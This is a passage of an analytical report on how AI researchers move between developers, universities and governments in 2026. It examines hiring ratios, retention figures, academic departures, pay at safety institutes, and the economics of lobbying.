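Some of the best-known moves of 2026 were from Google to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are smaller, although people would mostly move to larger developers if pay and computing power decided where researchers work. A few well-known researchers are a poor sample, so it is better to compare how many people each developer gains and loses. Most of the available figures come from Zeki Data and SignalFire, two companies that collect career data from public profiles. These figures are easy to misread because a fast-growing developer can do well on them even if it keeps its staff no better than its rivals do.

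### Google DeepMind's falling ratio

Zeki Data, a British company, calculates the ratio of hires to departures over a period. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. In 2025, the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

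The two developers that belong to very large companies therefore have the lowest ratios. But some of the people who left DeepMind moved to another large company. Of those who left in the twelve months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and 40% elsewhere.

Zeki's analysis covers 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. It includes research scientists, several kinds of engineer and "members of technical staff", a title AI companies use for both scientists and engineers. It excludes managers and executives, so it may omit some of the most publicised departures.

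DeepMind probably had a net gain of specialists in large language models and systems that combine text with images or sound. Zeki reports a net loss of this expertise because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But DeepMind hired about two people for each one who left, so for every 100 leavers it lost about 19 such specialists and hired about 31.

DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki found that hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If hiring in the region grew at that rate for three years, the number of people DeepMind hired there fell by about 30%, compared with a drop of about 62% in its share.

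### How growth changes the ratio

A developer has to replace the people who leave and then hire more if it wants to grow. Dividing both kinds of hire by the number of leavers gives

arrivals-to-departures ratio = 1 + (growth rate ÷ exit rate).

The first two developers in the table are invented, and each loses exactly 10% of its staff a year. This is close to the 9% attrition among engineers that SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm with its own career database, gives in its report on large technology companies and start-ups. All percentages are shares of the staff at the start of the year.

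| Developer | Growth | Exits | Hires | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles its staff | 100% | 10% | 110% | 11 to 1 |
| Grows slowly | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 |
| Anthropic | 152% | about 7% | about 159% | 22 to 1 |
| OpenAI | 97% | about 21% | about 118% | 5.7 to 1 |

Employees of the two invented developers are equally likely to leave, yet one has a ratio more than five times the other's.

Zeki provides the growth rates and ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the exit rates are calculated from these using the formula. The exit rates are rough estimates because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. Still, they suggest that Anthropic kept its researchers better than OpenAI did. Faster growth accounts for much of Anthropic's lead over DeepMind, whose research and engineering staff grew by 27% a year. If Anthropic had grown at that rate and its exit rate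 had stayed the same, its ratio would have been a little under 5 to 1.

DeepMind's decline is harder to interpret. If it grew steadily by 27% a year, the fall in its ratio from 12 to 2 means its exit rate rose from about 2.5% to 27%. If instead 10% of its staff left every year, its growth must have slowed from 110% to 10%. The truth is probably in between. The starting ratio may also be unusual, because Google merged its Google Brain research group into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted transferred staff as new hires, the ratio for that quarter would be too high. Nolan reports no correction for these transfers or for growth, but mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic started from a much smaller base.

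### Moves between two developers

In earlier, widely repeated figures, SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

Such ratios depend on how many people each developer employs. Suppose 80 engineers leave a developer with 4,000 for a rival with 1,000, and 10 move the other way. The ratio is 8 to 1, but the larger developer lost 2% of its engineers and the smaller one lost 1%, so an engineer at the larger developer was only twice as likely to move to the other.

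The number of job openings matters too. If the smaller developer hired 800 engineers that year and the larger one hired 400, somebody looking for a new job would have found twice as many openings at the smaller one. A fairer measure of how strongly one developer attracts another's staff is

moves from A to B ÷ (staff at A × hires at B).

In this example, the result is one in 40,000 in both directions, so the ratio of 8 to 1 is consistent with engineers having no preference between the two employers.

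SignalFire's phrase "more likely" suggests that it compared rates, but its notes on method do not mention correcting for headcount or openings. If the 11 to 1 ratio for DeepMind is based on counts of people, and DeepMind had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, adjusting for headcount would reduce the ratio to less than 3 to 1. SignalFire expected part of the imbalance because Anthropic was new and fashionable, while DeepMind had a larger team and many long-serving staff.

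SignalFire's retention rates are more useful for comparing developers of different sizes. The share of people hired in a given period who were still employed there two years later was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. New hiring cannot inflate these percentages, because they follow the same people over time. Retention also had no simple relationship with size, since DeepMind belongs to one of the world's largest companies and almost matched Anthropic, though its non-compete clauses may have helped it keep staff.

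The gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean much. Everyone in these groups had joined at least two years earlier, when Anthropic was a small company. If Anthropic's group had 200 people, the gap would have closed if four of them had decided differently. Its rate also excludes anyone who joined after the company became rich. Meta's figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn, the source of the profiles, does not list its AI division separately.

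Another SignalFire report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), is hard to reconcile with Zeki's data. It put the growth of engineering teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta at only two to three times their losses. If Anthropic's ratio of hires to exits was 3 to 1 while it grew by 152% a year, departures would have equalled 76% of its starting staff. That is implausible for a company that kept 80% of its recruits for two years. SignalFire and Zeki count different jobs, and SignalFire's engineers include many people who do not work on models. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) also warned that retention at the start-ups is hard to judge because they have few staff and short histories.

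SignalFire invests in start-ups and uses these reports to advertise its database, so it has some interest in showing that small companies can win. However, its August 2025 report also named Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the best at keeping engineers. One reason it gave, which follows directly from size, is that an engineer bored at Google Search can move to Android without leaving the company.

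### What a decade of job changes adds

Academic studies cover many more companies than Zeki and SignalFire do, but provide less information about frontier labs. Li and colleagues, whose estimates of how past hiring predicts new hiring are discussed earlier in this report, identified AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for 213 terms. They recorded a move whenever someone's next job was at a different parent company, and built separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They included only publicly listed companies, so a researcher who left Google for OpenAI disappears from the data.

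Hiring of AI workers from other firms became much more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of firms that made the most such hires accounted for 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73% in 2022. The equivalent share for other workers stayed at about 83%, so AI hiring moved closer to the level of concentration that already existed in other hiring.

Different firms were at the centre of each region's network. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple led the American network. Two consultancies, Accenture and Capgemini, led in Europe, followed by manufacturers such as Airbus. The online platforms Sea, Grab and GoTo led in Southeast Asia. Past hiring also gave a bigger advantage in Southeast Asia, where a firm with ten times as many past AI hires could expect about 17 times as many new ones, compared with about 11 times in the United States and Europe.

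Yet Southeast Asia also had the least stable leading group. Only 32% of the most central tenth of firms stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with 66.9% in Europe and 72.6% in the United States. Large employers took a growing share of AI workers, but they were not always the same employers.

The turnover is weaker evidence against the importance of size than it may seem. The American network had 2,255 firms in 2022, so its top tenth contained about 225. Firms could move in and out of the lower part of that group every year while Amazon and Alphabet stayed at the top. There are also fewer AI workers than other workers, so a handful of hires can change a firm's rank, and some of the extra turnover in AI networks could be due to chance.

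In *AI Spillover is Different*, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) traced workers' moves among more than 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023 to estimate how hiring AI workers from other firms affects a company's productivity. The gains were two to three times those from hiring other IT workers. They came mainly from recruits whose previous employers had few layers of management and tested new ideas quickly. Recruits from firms without these traits brought little benefit.

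With older IT, the most useful recruits typically came from large firms with standard procedures that could be copied. AI workers seem to learn more from experimenting and from working closely with other departments. Wang and colleagues tested how firms were organised, not how large they were, and a large company can have a flat structure. Their results are still bad for small developers, because richer rivals have good reason to hire from flat, experimental companies if those companies produce the most valuable recruits.

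### Departures from Google in 2026

John Jumper, a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June, and two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. By Zeki's count, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have since left DeepMind. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Three other well-known Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left with him. On the same day Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, stepped down as its chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

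Dean's departure was much less of a loss to Google than Jumper's, at least commercially. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Google is an investor in Discovery Loop and will provide its cloud computing. If the start-up succeeds, Google will share in the gains as well as selling it computing power. A small employer could not have afforded to keep such a connection with departing staff. Yet leaving for a start-up that Google funds counts the same as leaving for OpenAI in an arrivals-to-departures ratio.

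Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May to work on pre-training, the large training runs that give a model its basic knowledge. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) called the hire a major coup. Karpathy had already left OpenAI for a second time and started a company that worked on AI and education, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic* (2026). He therefore moved from a small start-up to a much larger developer, as the simple theory of size would predict.

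### Why Thinking Machines lost its founders

Mira Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, recruited 20 people from OpenAI before it announced itself, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). It then raised about $2 billion, a record for a first funding round in Silicon Valley. Within a year it was losing people to larger developers. Meta and OpenAI had already hired some of its founders when Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. In July, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder within a year to announce that she was leaving, and she then reportedly returned to OpenAI too.

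*Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gives several reasons besides cash pay why new laboratories struggle to keep people. Shares in these laboratories may eventually be worth a great deal, but employees have to wait longer and take more risk. Employees can sell Google and Meta shares within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing stock market listings at the time.

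Shares in a small company have more room to rise, which can attract researchers, but the risk of failure can make them worth less than shares in a larger company. Suppose a start-up has a 5% chance of success, and its shares will rise tenfold if it succeeds and become worthless if it fails. A grant of those shares is worth, on average, half its stated value. A grant with the same stated value at a larger company whose shares will almost certainly rise by 50% is worth three times as much. The best financial offer may therefore come from a company that has proved itself but has not yet listed, such as Anthropic or OpenAI in early 2026.

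Computing power was another problem. New laboratories can use most of their chips for research because they have few customers to serve, but Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, gives priority to its largest buyers. Some Thinking Machines employees were also frustrated that the company had no clear product plan. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that this had improved and that the departures were mostly about money.

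The same researcher suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising by hiring its best-known staff. There is no direct evidence of this, but small companies are more exposed to the tactic. A 10% exit rate would be unremarkable at a large company, but if the five people who leave a 50-person start-up are founders, investors may reconsider whether to fund it.

Weng, by contrast, said she left because being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A large developer can offer researchers work without the burden of running a company, an advantage of size that pay figures don't show.

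### Moves between Chinese developers

Senior AI staff in China also changed jobs often in 2026. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) counted more than 100 moves in important AI posts over about a year. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), an English summary of that report, described all of them as departures from the largest internet companies. The original count also included moves at six leading start-ups, so it does not measure how many people the largest companies lost.

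ByteDance appeared to lose the most people, but Allen, a partner at the recruitment firm 博思人才, told Tech星球 that this was largely an illusion caused by the size of its AI workforce. Allen earns a living from such moves and may prefer to present them as normal, but a larger workforce does lose more people at the same departure rate. The almost 70 technical staff who left ByteDance's Seed division would be about 14% of a team of 500 but about 3.5% of a team of 2,000. Without Seed's headcount, the number of departures doesn't show whether people there were unusually keen to leave.

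Many of these people moved from one large company to another. Nearly 30 people who left Seed joined one large Chinese company, which ChinaTechNews identifies as Tencent. ByteDance and Tencent were also the two biggest recruiters of people changing employers. Others left to start companies, including Lin Junyang, who had led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models. Wu Tian, a vice-president of Baidu, went to Sany, which makes heavy machinery.

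DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two much smaller developers, kept their staff better, according to Allen. Hardly any of DeepSeek's core members had left to start companies. Some start-ups now match or exceed large companies' cash pay, which they can afford because they need only a dozen or so key people. One leading start-up raised the pay of its most important staff to around 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) a year after a large company tried to hire them at triple their salaries. Thinking Machines was also small and well funded but, unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, had not released a leading model of its own.

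The direction of movement in China also changed faster than company sizes did. In 2025 many start-ups stopped building general-purpose models, and their researchers went to ByteDance and Tencent, which were still building them. In 2026 more people left the large companies for start-ups that were building AI agents, robots and other applications. ByteDance was very large in both years, so researchers seem to have cared more about where the interesting work was than about the size of their employer.

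### Explaining the moves

Google's total resources grew after 2023, so they cannot explain why DeepMind's position worsened. Relative size is a more plausible explanation. At the growth rates Zeki reports, the ratio of Anthropic's research and engineering staff to DeepMind's roughly doubled every year. Google's money had not become less useful, but by 2026 several rivals had enough to compete with it for AI researchers, whereas few did in 2023.

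Growth also creates openings, so someone leaving DeepMind for any reason is more likely to join a developer that is hiring thousands of people. This probably explains much of the flow to Anthropic, even if Anthropic has no special appeal, but it does not explain why people wanted to leave Google.

Current and former DeepMind employees interviewed for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) attributed departures to aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind and the hope of getting rich from shares in companies that were about to list. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time to catch up. Google replied that people regularly move between technology companies, but it had also paid some staff large retention bonuses, so it was evidently worried about losing them. Nolan spoke to only four current and former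 employees, and unhappy people may be more willing to talk to a reporter.

The expected gains from a listing are easier to test than the other explanations, because Anthropic listed in November 2026 and OpenAI had not. If those gains were the main attraction, researchers should now start to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, and Anthropic should lose more people once its employees can freely sell their shares. If neither happens, the gains mattered less than DeepMind's staff supposed.

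Google's Gemini 3 model outperformed its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google was behind several of them and had repeatedly missed release dates for a larger model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. The DeepMind engineers blamed the company for neglecting coding. Falling behind clearly hurt morale, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Google was also trying to catch up in the spring of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, when DeepMind's ratio was 12 to 1.

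Research freedom had meanwhile declined at DeepMind. In 2025 the laboratory introduced stricter publication reviews and a six-month delay for some generative AI papers. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 suddenly had to build products for Google. This may explain why researchers such as David Silver, whose London start-up Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion, left to start their own companies. It is a less convincing reason for moving to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also have products to sell and secrets to keep. Those who went there may instead have wanted more influence over the work.

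For a few people, the developer's mission was decisive. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June over Google's agreement to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 because doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, and said that employees were staying anyway. Anthropic's mission was much the same when it was small and unlisted, so the mission alone cannot explain why so many more people joined later. By August 2026 Amodei was reportedly worried that some new recruits were coming for the money.

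## What concentrated hiring does to universities, governments and independent safety research

When an AI developer hires a professor, a university loses a teacher as well as a researcher, and the public may lose an expert with no stake in the company's success. A move from Google to Anthropic has neither effect, because the researcher already worked for a developer. Developers' offers can also raise the going rate for everyone with the same skills, so universities and governments lose staff or cannot recruit. With fewer professors, universities can supervise fewer students, and those students have good reason to choose topics that interest companies. Eventually, officials who want an independent opinion may have fewer people to ask. There is good evidence on pay and departures, but much less on independent expertise.

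### Who leaves universities

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021 by linking academic papers to US Census Bureau employment records. The employment records made it possible to track researchers even after they stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

The highest salaries grew much faster in industry than in universities. At the 99th percentile, annual pay for researchers rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities (in 2015 dollars). The gap grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. These figures leave out any rise in the value of employees' shares. Average university pay for AI researchers fell by 22% after inflation, probably in part because the field took on more doctoral students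 and part-time teachers, who earn less.

The share of university AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from about 2.2% at the start of the 2010s to 3.4% by 2021. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. After 2017, the share of young researchers moving to large, established companies each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to other companies stayed at 2.6%.

"Established" here means at least 20 years old, with at least 1,000 employees. Google was founded in 1998, so part of the increase may come from Google reaching the 20-year threshold. That does not explain the whole increase, because moves to other companies should then have fallen, and they did not. Throughout the period, Meta was too young to count as established, despite its size.

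New graduates have also turned away from universities. In 2011, 40.9% of new American AI PhDs took jobs in industry and 41.6% in academia, but by 2022 the shares were 70.7% and 20%, according to *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence* (2025). *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), which covers about 150,000 researchers around the world, found a smaller shift among computer scientists in general. Among those with PhDs, the share working in academia three years after graduation fell from about 61% in 2005 to 47% in 2020, while the share at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM rose from 5% to 11%. Academia therefore lost more of its share to other employers (8 percentage points) than to these six companies (6 points).

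The evidence for 2026 is limited to names and rough counts. According to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (*AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学*, 2026), The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, though some of them may have left their universities years ago. The Information's list of recent departures, which 张 relays in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, includes Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois, who both joined Meta in July.

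Developers also recruit outside computer science. Between May and July, Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, according to Tiku's *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026). Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won his field's most prestigious award in July and immediately announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, says she worries about losing faculty to AI companies, and two of her professors are away this year (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026).

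### What "100 times more likely" compares

*How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (2026), an essay by Sanders and Schneier in the journal Nature, reports that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers ten years in with an average number of citations.

The number comes from *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenAlex, an open database of academic work. Sanders and Schneier put the sample at nearly seven million papers, but *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, lists it as 1.7 million papers by 143,000 researchers, published between 2000 and 2021. The larger count may include papers that Jurowetzki and colleagues collected but left out of their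 main analysis.

The factor of 100 is a ratio of two predictions from a statistical model. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), an earlier paper from the same line of research, used a survival model to estimate the chance that someone still at a university would leave for industry, given characteristics such as their research topic and academic success.

The comparison changes both career stage and citations, so the hundredfold difference is their combined effect. If the two mattered equally and their effects multiplied, each would make a researcher ten times more likely to leave. The ratio also doesn't measure how many people leave. If an average ten-year veteran has a 0.05% chance of moving in a given year, a young star has a 5% chance, and about 95 out of 100 young stars stay that year. The veteran's chance cannot be above 1%, because the young star's would then exceed 100%.

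Comparing people by age alone gives a much smaller difference. 爱范儿 reports that in the data from Akcigit and colleagues, researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave as older ones. Both comparisons suggest that universities mainly lose people who would otherwise have taught for decades.

### Selection and the effect of moving

Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work became less novel and had less impact after they moved to industry. According to Wu and colleagues, citations and novelty fell further the longer researchers stayed there. The work also became less disruptive, meaning that later papers were less likely to cite it in place of earlier work.

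Selection could produce some of this decline. Suppose a researcher usually writes four papers a year, writes eight in a lucky year and gets a job at a company because of them. If the number then returns to four, the move will seem to have halved the researcher's output, although it would have fallen anyway.

Akcigit and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing people who left for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities. Both groups had been willing and able to change jobs, and their output had followed similar trends before the move. Three years after moving, those in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than those who stayed in academia. They also earned 63% more and obtained over six times as many patents. Patents were rare to begin with, however, and the chance of getting any in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. This is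 good evidence that moving to industry changes how much people publish, although those who chose it may already have been losing interest in papers.

Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether large companies pick people partly for recent success, and found that they do. ICLR, a leading AI conference, releases the papers it rejects along with reviewers' scores, and luck plays a part in which borderline papers get in. The researchers followed 18,000 people who submitted a paper for the first time between 2017 and 2020, giving more weight to rejected authors whose scores and careers resembled those of accepted authors. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six large companies by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points after two to three years.

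The effect was strongest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years, but among them it lasted only for men. Women with an accepted paper were more likely to get a tenure-track post, which can lead to a permanent professorship.

Miserocchi and colleagues had no similar element of chance to use in studying what happens after a move, so they compared people who joined the six companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, the output of those who joined companies had fallen by about 46% in AI and 65% in other areas of computer science relative to the tenure-track group. By a rough calculation, this removes 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other papers a year from public view. The estimate is too high if researchers hurry to publish before applying to companies, and too low if their output would have kept rising as fast as it did before they left. Tenure-track researchers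 also have to publish to keep their jobs, which makes them a demanding comparison group.

Yet people who joined the six companies became more likely to write AI papers that ranked in the most cited tenth. They became less likely to write such papers in other areas, or to write any paper that was cited at all. This doesn't necessarily contradict the decline in impact that Jurowetzki and colleagues found, because someone can write fewer papers overall but more highly cited ones. The six companies may also be better places for research than industry as a whole.

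Some researchers who publish less may be doing equally good work in secret, and others may be building products. A third possibility, which Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue for in a working paper, is that large companies are hoarding researchers and giving them little to do. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* treats this argument sceptically, noting that economists tend to blame monopoly for practices they don't understand. The rise in patents suggests that most of the people who moved were not idle. However, secret work is of little use to university lecturers or to safety researchers outside the company.

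### Research topics and company money

Developers can influence university research without hiring anyone. If a paper has to beat a company's model on a standard benchmark to attract attention, academics will work on whatever the benchmark measures. Nur Ahmed, who studies industry's role in AI research, told MIT Sloan that when industry's benchmarks win, later academic work tends to follow industry's lead. Subjects that matter to the public but make little money, such as public health and fairness, may then get less attention.

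In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) found some of this influence in about 9,000 papers whose authors had released their code. University teams still wrote most of the papers, and they worked differently from companies. But when academics worked with company researchers, their questions and methods were closer to industry's, and their papers and code were more successful. Academics who want recognition therefore have a reason to collaborate with companies even without pressure to do so.

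*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) measured company funding directly, using the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of all papers between 2018 and 2022, so companies did not control the field's grants. These figures probably miss much of the research inside companies, since employees seldom thank their employer for funding. Although the title refers to Big Tech, the study counts any corporate funder as industry, including small companies.

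Of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. Companies may have chosen to fund teams that were already likely to succeed, so this gap does not establish that company money improves research. Industry-funded papers also cited newer work and were more likely to cite one another, but the difference in citing one another was only about 2%, which is weak evidence that industry-funded research is insular.

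### How companies and universities complement each other

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more favourable picture of company research. It compares conference papers from 1995 to 2020 by university, company and mixed teams. Among papers published in 2015, company teams' papers were 74% more likely than university teams' papers to be in the most cited tenth. In 2022, company teams produced 25 leading models and university teams produced two.

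University teams did better on novelty, which Liang and colleagues judged by how unusual a paper's combinations of sources were. In 2020, university teams' median score on one such measure was 2.8 times that of company teams. Mixed teams were the most cited overall, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for field and team size. Working with academics also did not make company research more novel.

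Company papers also scored 42% higher on disruption, which appears to conflict with the finding that researchers become less disruptive after joining a company. Both results can be true because the two studies make different comparisons. If companies hire the most original academics, their teams can produce more disruptive work than the average university, even if each recruit's work would have been more disruptive had they stayed. The high quality of company research therefore does not rule out that the hiring sets science back.

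Universities also remain the main source of highly cited AI research, even though industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to *The New Gravity* (2026). Academics still publish most of the papers, so they can produce more highly cited work in total than companies even if a smaller share of their papers is highly cited. They depend on companies for the models they study, while companies need the staff that universities train.

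### Students, founders and people who return

After tenured AI professors left a university, fewer of its students founded AI companies, according to research by Gofman and Jin summarised in the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. The effect was strongest for master's and doctoral students and when the professors worked on deep learning, the method behind today's models. By hiring professors, large developers may therefore face fewer new competitors, whether or not they intend this.

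Academics who leave universities can also create competitors. In the census data, young academics moved to smaller or newer companies at the same rate after 2017 as before. Some academics start their own companies. One of Akcigit's former doctoral students left a tenured job in Pittsburgh to found an AI start-up. Founders can also train young researchers, although start-ups are less likely than universities to let them publish.

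About 70% of academics who moved to industry were still there five years later, which suggests that up to 30% had returned to academia. Others take a second job without leaving their university. The share of university AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–16 to 11.5% in 2017–21, and these figures miss most consulting work.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told The Information that professors used to come back from companies and teach students what they had learned there, but that he expects most colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's computing power for a university with little equipment. His prediction is plausible, but the available figures on returns to universities mostly cover people who left for companies before ChatGPT, when the gap in computing power was smaller.

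Universities can still recruit in fields where researchers need few chips. Palmer (2026) reports in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* that they are competing to hire philosophers who specialise in AI, although the humanities job market is otherwise very poor. These philosophers can examine what developers ought to do, but they cannot replace engineers who can check whether a model is safe.

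### Government institutes

Governments need their own technical staff to check what developers tell them. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, advertised technical jobs paying £65,000 to £145,000 (about $190,000). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work in the United States, where ordinary federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000.

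Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 work out to about $1.2 million a year for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September. The figure may include share awards, payroll taxes and other costs, so it is not a typical salary. But it is about six times the top of the British range, and the best-paid researchers at developers earn much more than the average employee.

The British institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The American one began with far less money. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, Congress provided up to $10 million for it, which would cover about 14 hours of Anthropic's personnel expenses at the 2026 rate. Testing models takes fewer people than building them, so a government doesn't need to match a developer's headcount, but it does need a few people as good as the developer's own experts, and it has to hire them from the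 same small group.

Some experts have accepted government pay. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute, and Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the American one in 2024. An institute can offer them work on several developers' models and a direct role in public policy, which no single developer can. This can attract a few senior people, but it may not be enough for younger ones with rent and student debt to pay.

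Governments that cannot hire enough experts can consult academics, so they are also affected when academics leave universities. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as developers recruit professors and students. The economists who joined Google and Anthropic will still write for policymakers, but some observers told Tiku that corporate backing could distort such work. An economist who finds that AI destroys many jobs might have more trouble publishing that result at a company that sells AI.

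### Where safety researchers work

AI safety researchers try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. They work at developers, universities, government institutes and independent non-profits. According to an informal estimate from an online discussion, more than half of them work at Anthropic, but this figure is easy to misread.

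The estimator thought Anthropic had about 55% of the "talent-weighted" safety staff within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The weighting counted people the estimator considered more talented as more than one person. The estimate left out safety researchers outside the movement, including many at universities and other developers. The estimator relied on personal spreadsheets. A list of organisations with full-time safety staff gave Anthropic an even higher share, but the estimator thought this was an overcount. Another participant doubted the 55% figure, especially if it was meant to include non-technical staff.

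Weighting by talent can greatly change the result. Suppose Anthropic employs 300 of 1,000 safety researchers, or 30%. If each of them counts three times as much as a researcher elsewhere, Anthropic's share becomes 900 out of 1,600, or 56%. The estimate could therefore be right even if most safety researchers work elsewhere. A plain count by employer would be more useful, but it would need a rule for who counts as a safety researcher, because someone who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing both safety work and product work.

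Even if Anthropic employs an unusually large share of safety researchers, size is a poor explanation, since Alphabet is much larger. Anthropic's safety mission attracted these researchers when the company was still small, and its later wealth let it hire many more.

Safety researchers can do some work at a large developer that they could not do elsewhere. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor who joined Google DeepMind, wanted the data, computing power and budget that research on the safety of frontier models requires, according to 爱范儿. A developer's own staff can also study a model before its release and persuade colleagues to fix it, while an independent group may get access only after millions of people are using it.

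The disadvantage is that outsiders may not learn what these researchers discover. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes how a developer might keep a safety technique to itself to stay ahead of competitors. A rival could then release a model the technique would have made safer, and independent groups could waste months on a problem the developer has already solved. Developers may also have better reasons for not publishing. Writing a paper takes time, some results could help people misuse AI, and a published safety test can end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test.

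Independent groups, like small start-ups, are also more vulnerable to losing staff, and may have to abandon a project when one researcher leaves. If the researcher moves to a developer, the project may continue there with far more computing power, but the developer would decide whether to share the results.

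## How size turns into lobbying

Developers influence officials partly through their experts and partly through lobbying. Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter, so lobbying is easier to compare with company size than most other forms of political influence.

Larger firms have more reason to lobby. A Washington office has fixed costs, since a firm with 50 employees has to find lobbyists, teach them what it wants and learn which officials matter, just as a firm with 50,000 does. A large firm also gets more of the benefit from lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that groups often fail to pursue an interest all their members share. A favourable rule helps every company in the industry, including those that did nothing to get it, so each would rather let another pay, which economists call free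 riding. But a company that receives a large enough share of the benefit will pay even if the others don't.

### When lobbying alone pays

A developer gains from lobbying alone if

s × Δp × V > F

where V is the value of a rule to the whole industry, Δp is the increase in its chance of passing, s is the developer's share of the benefit, and F is the cost of the lobbying.

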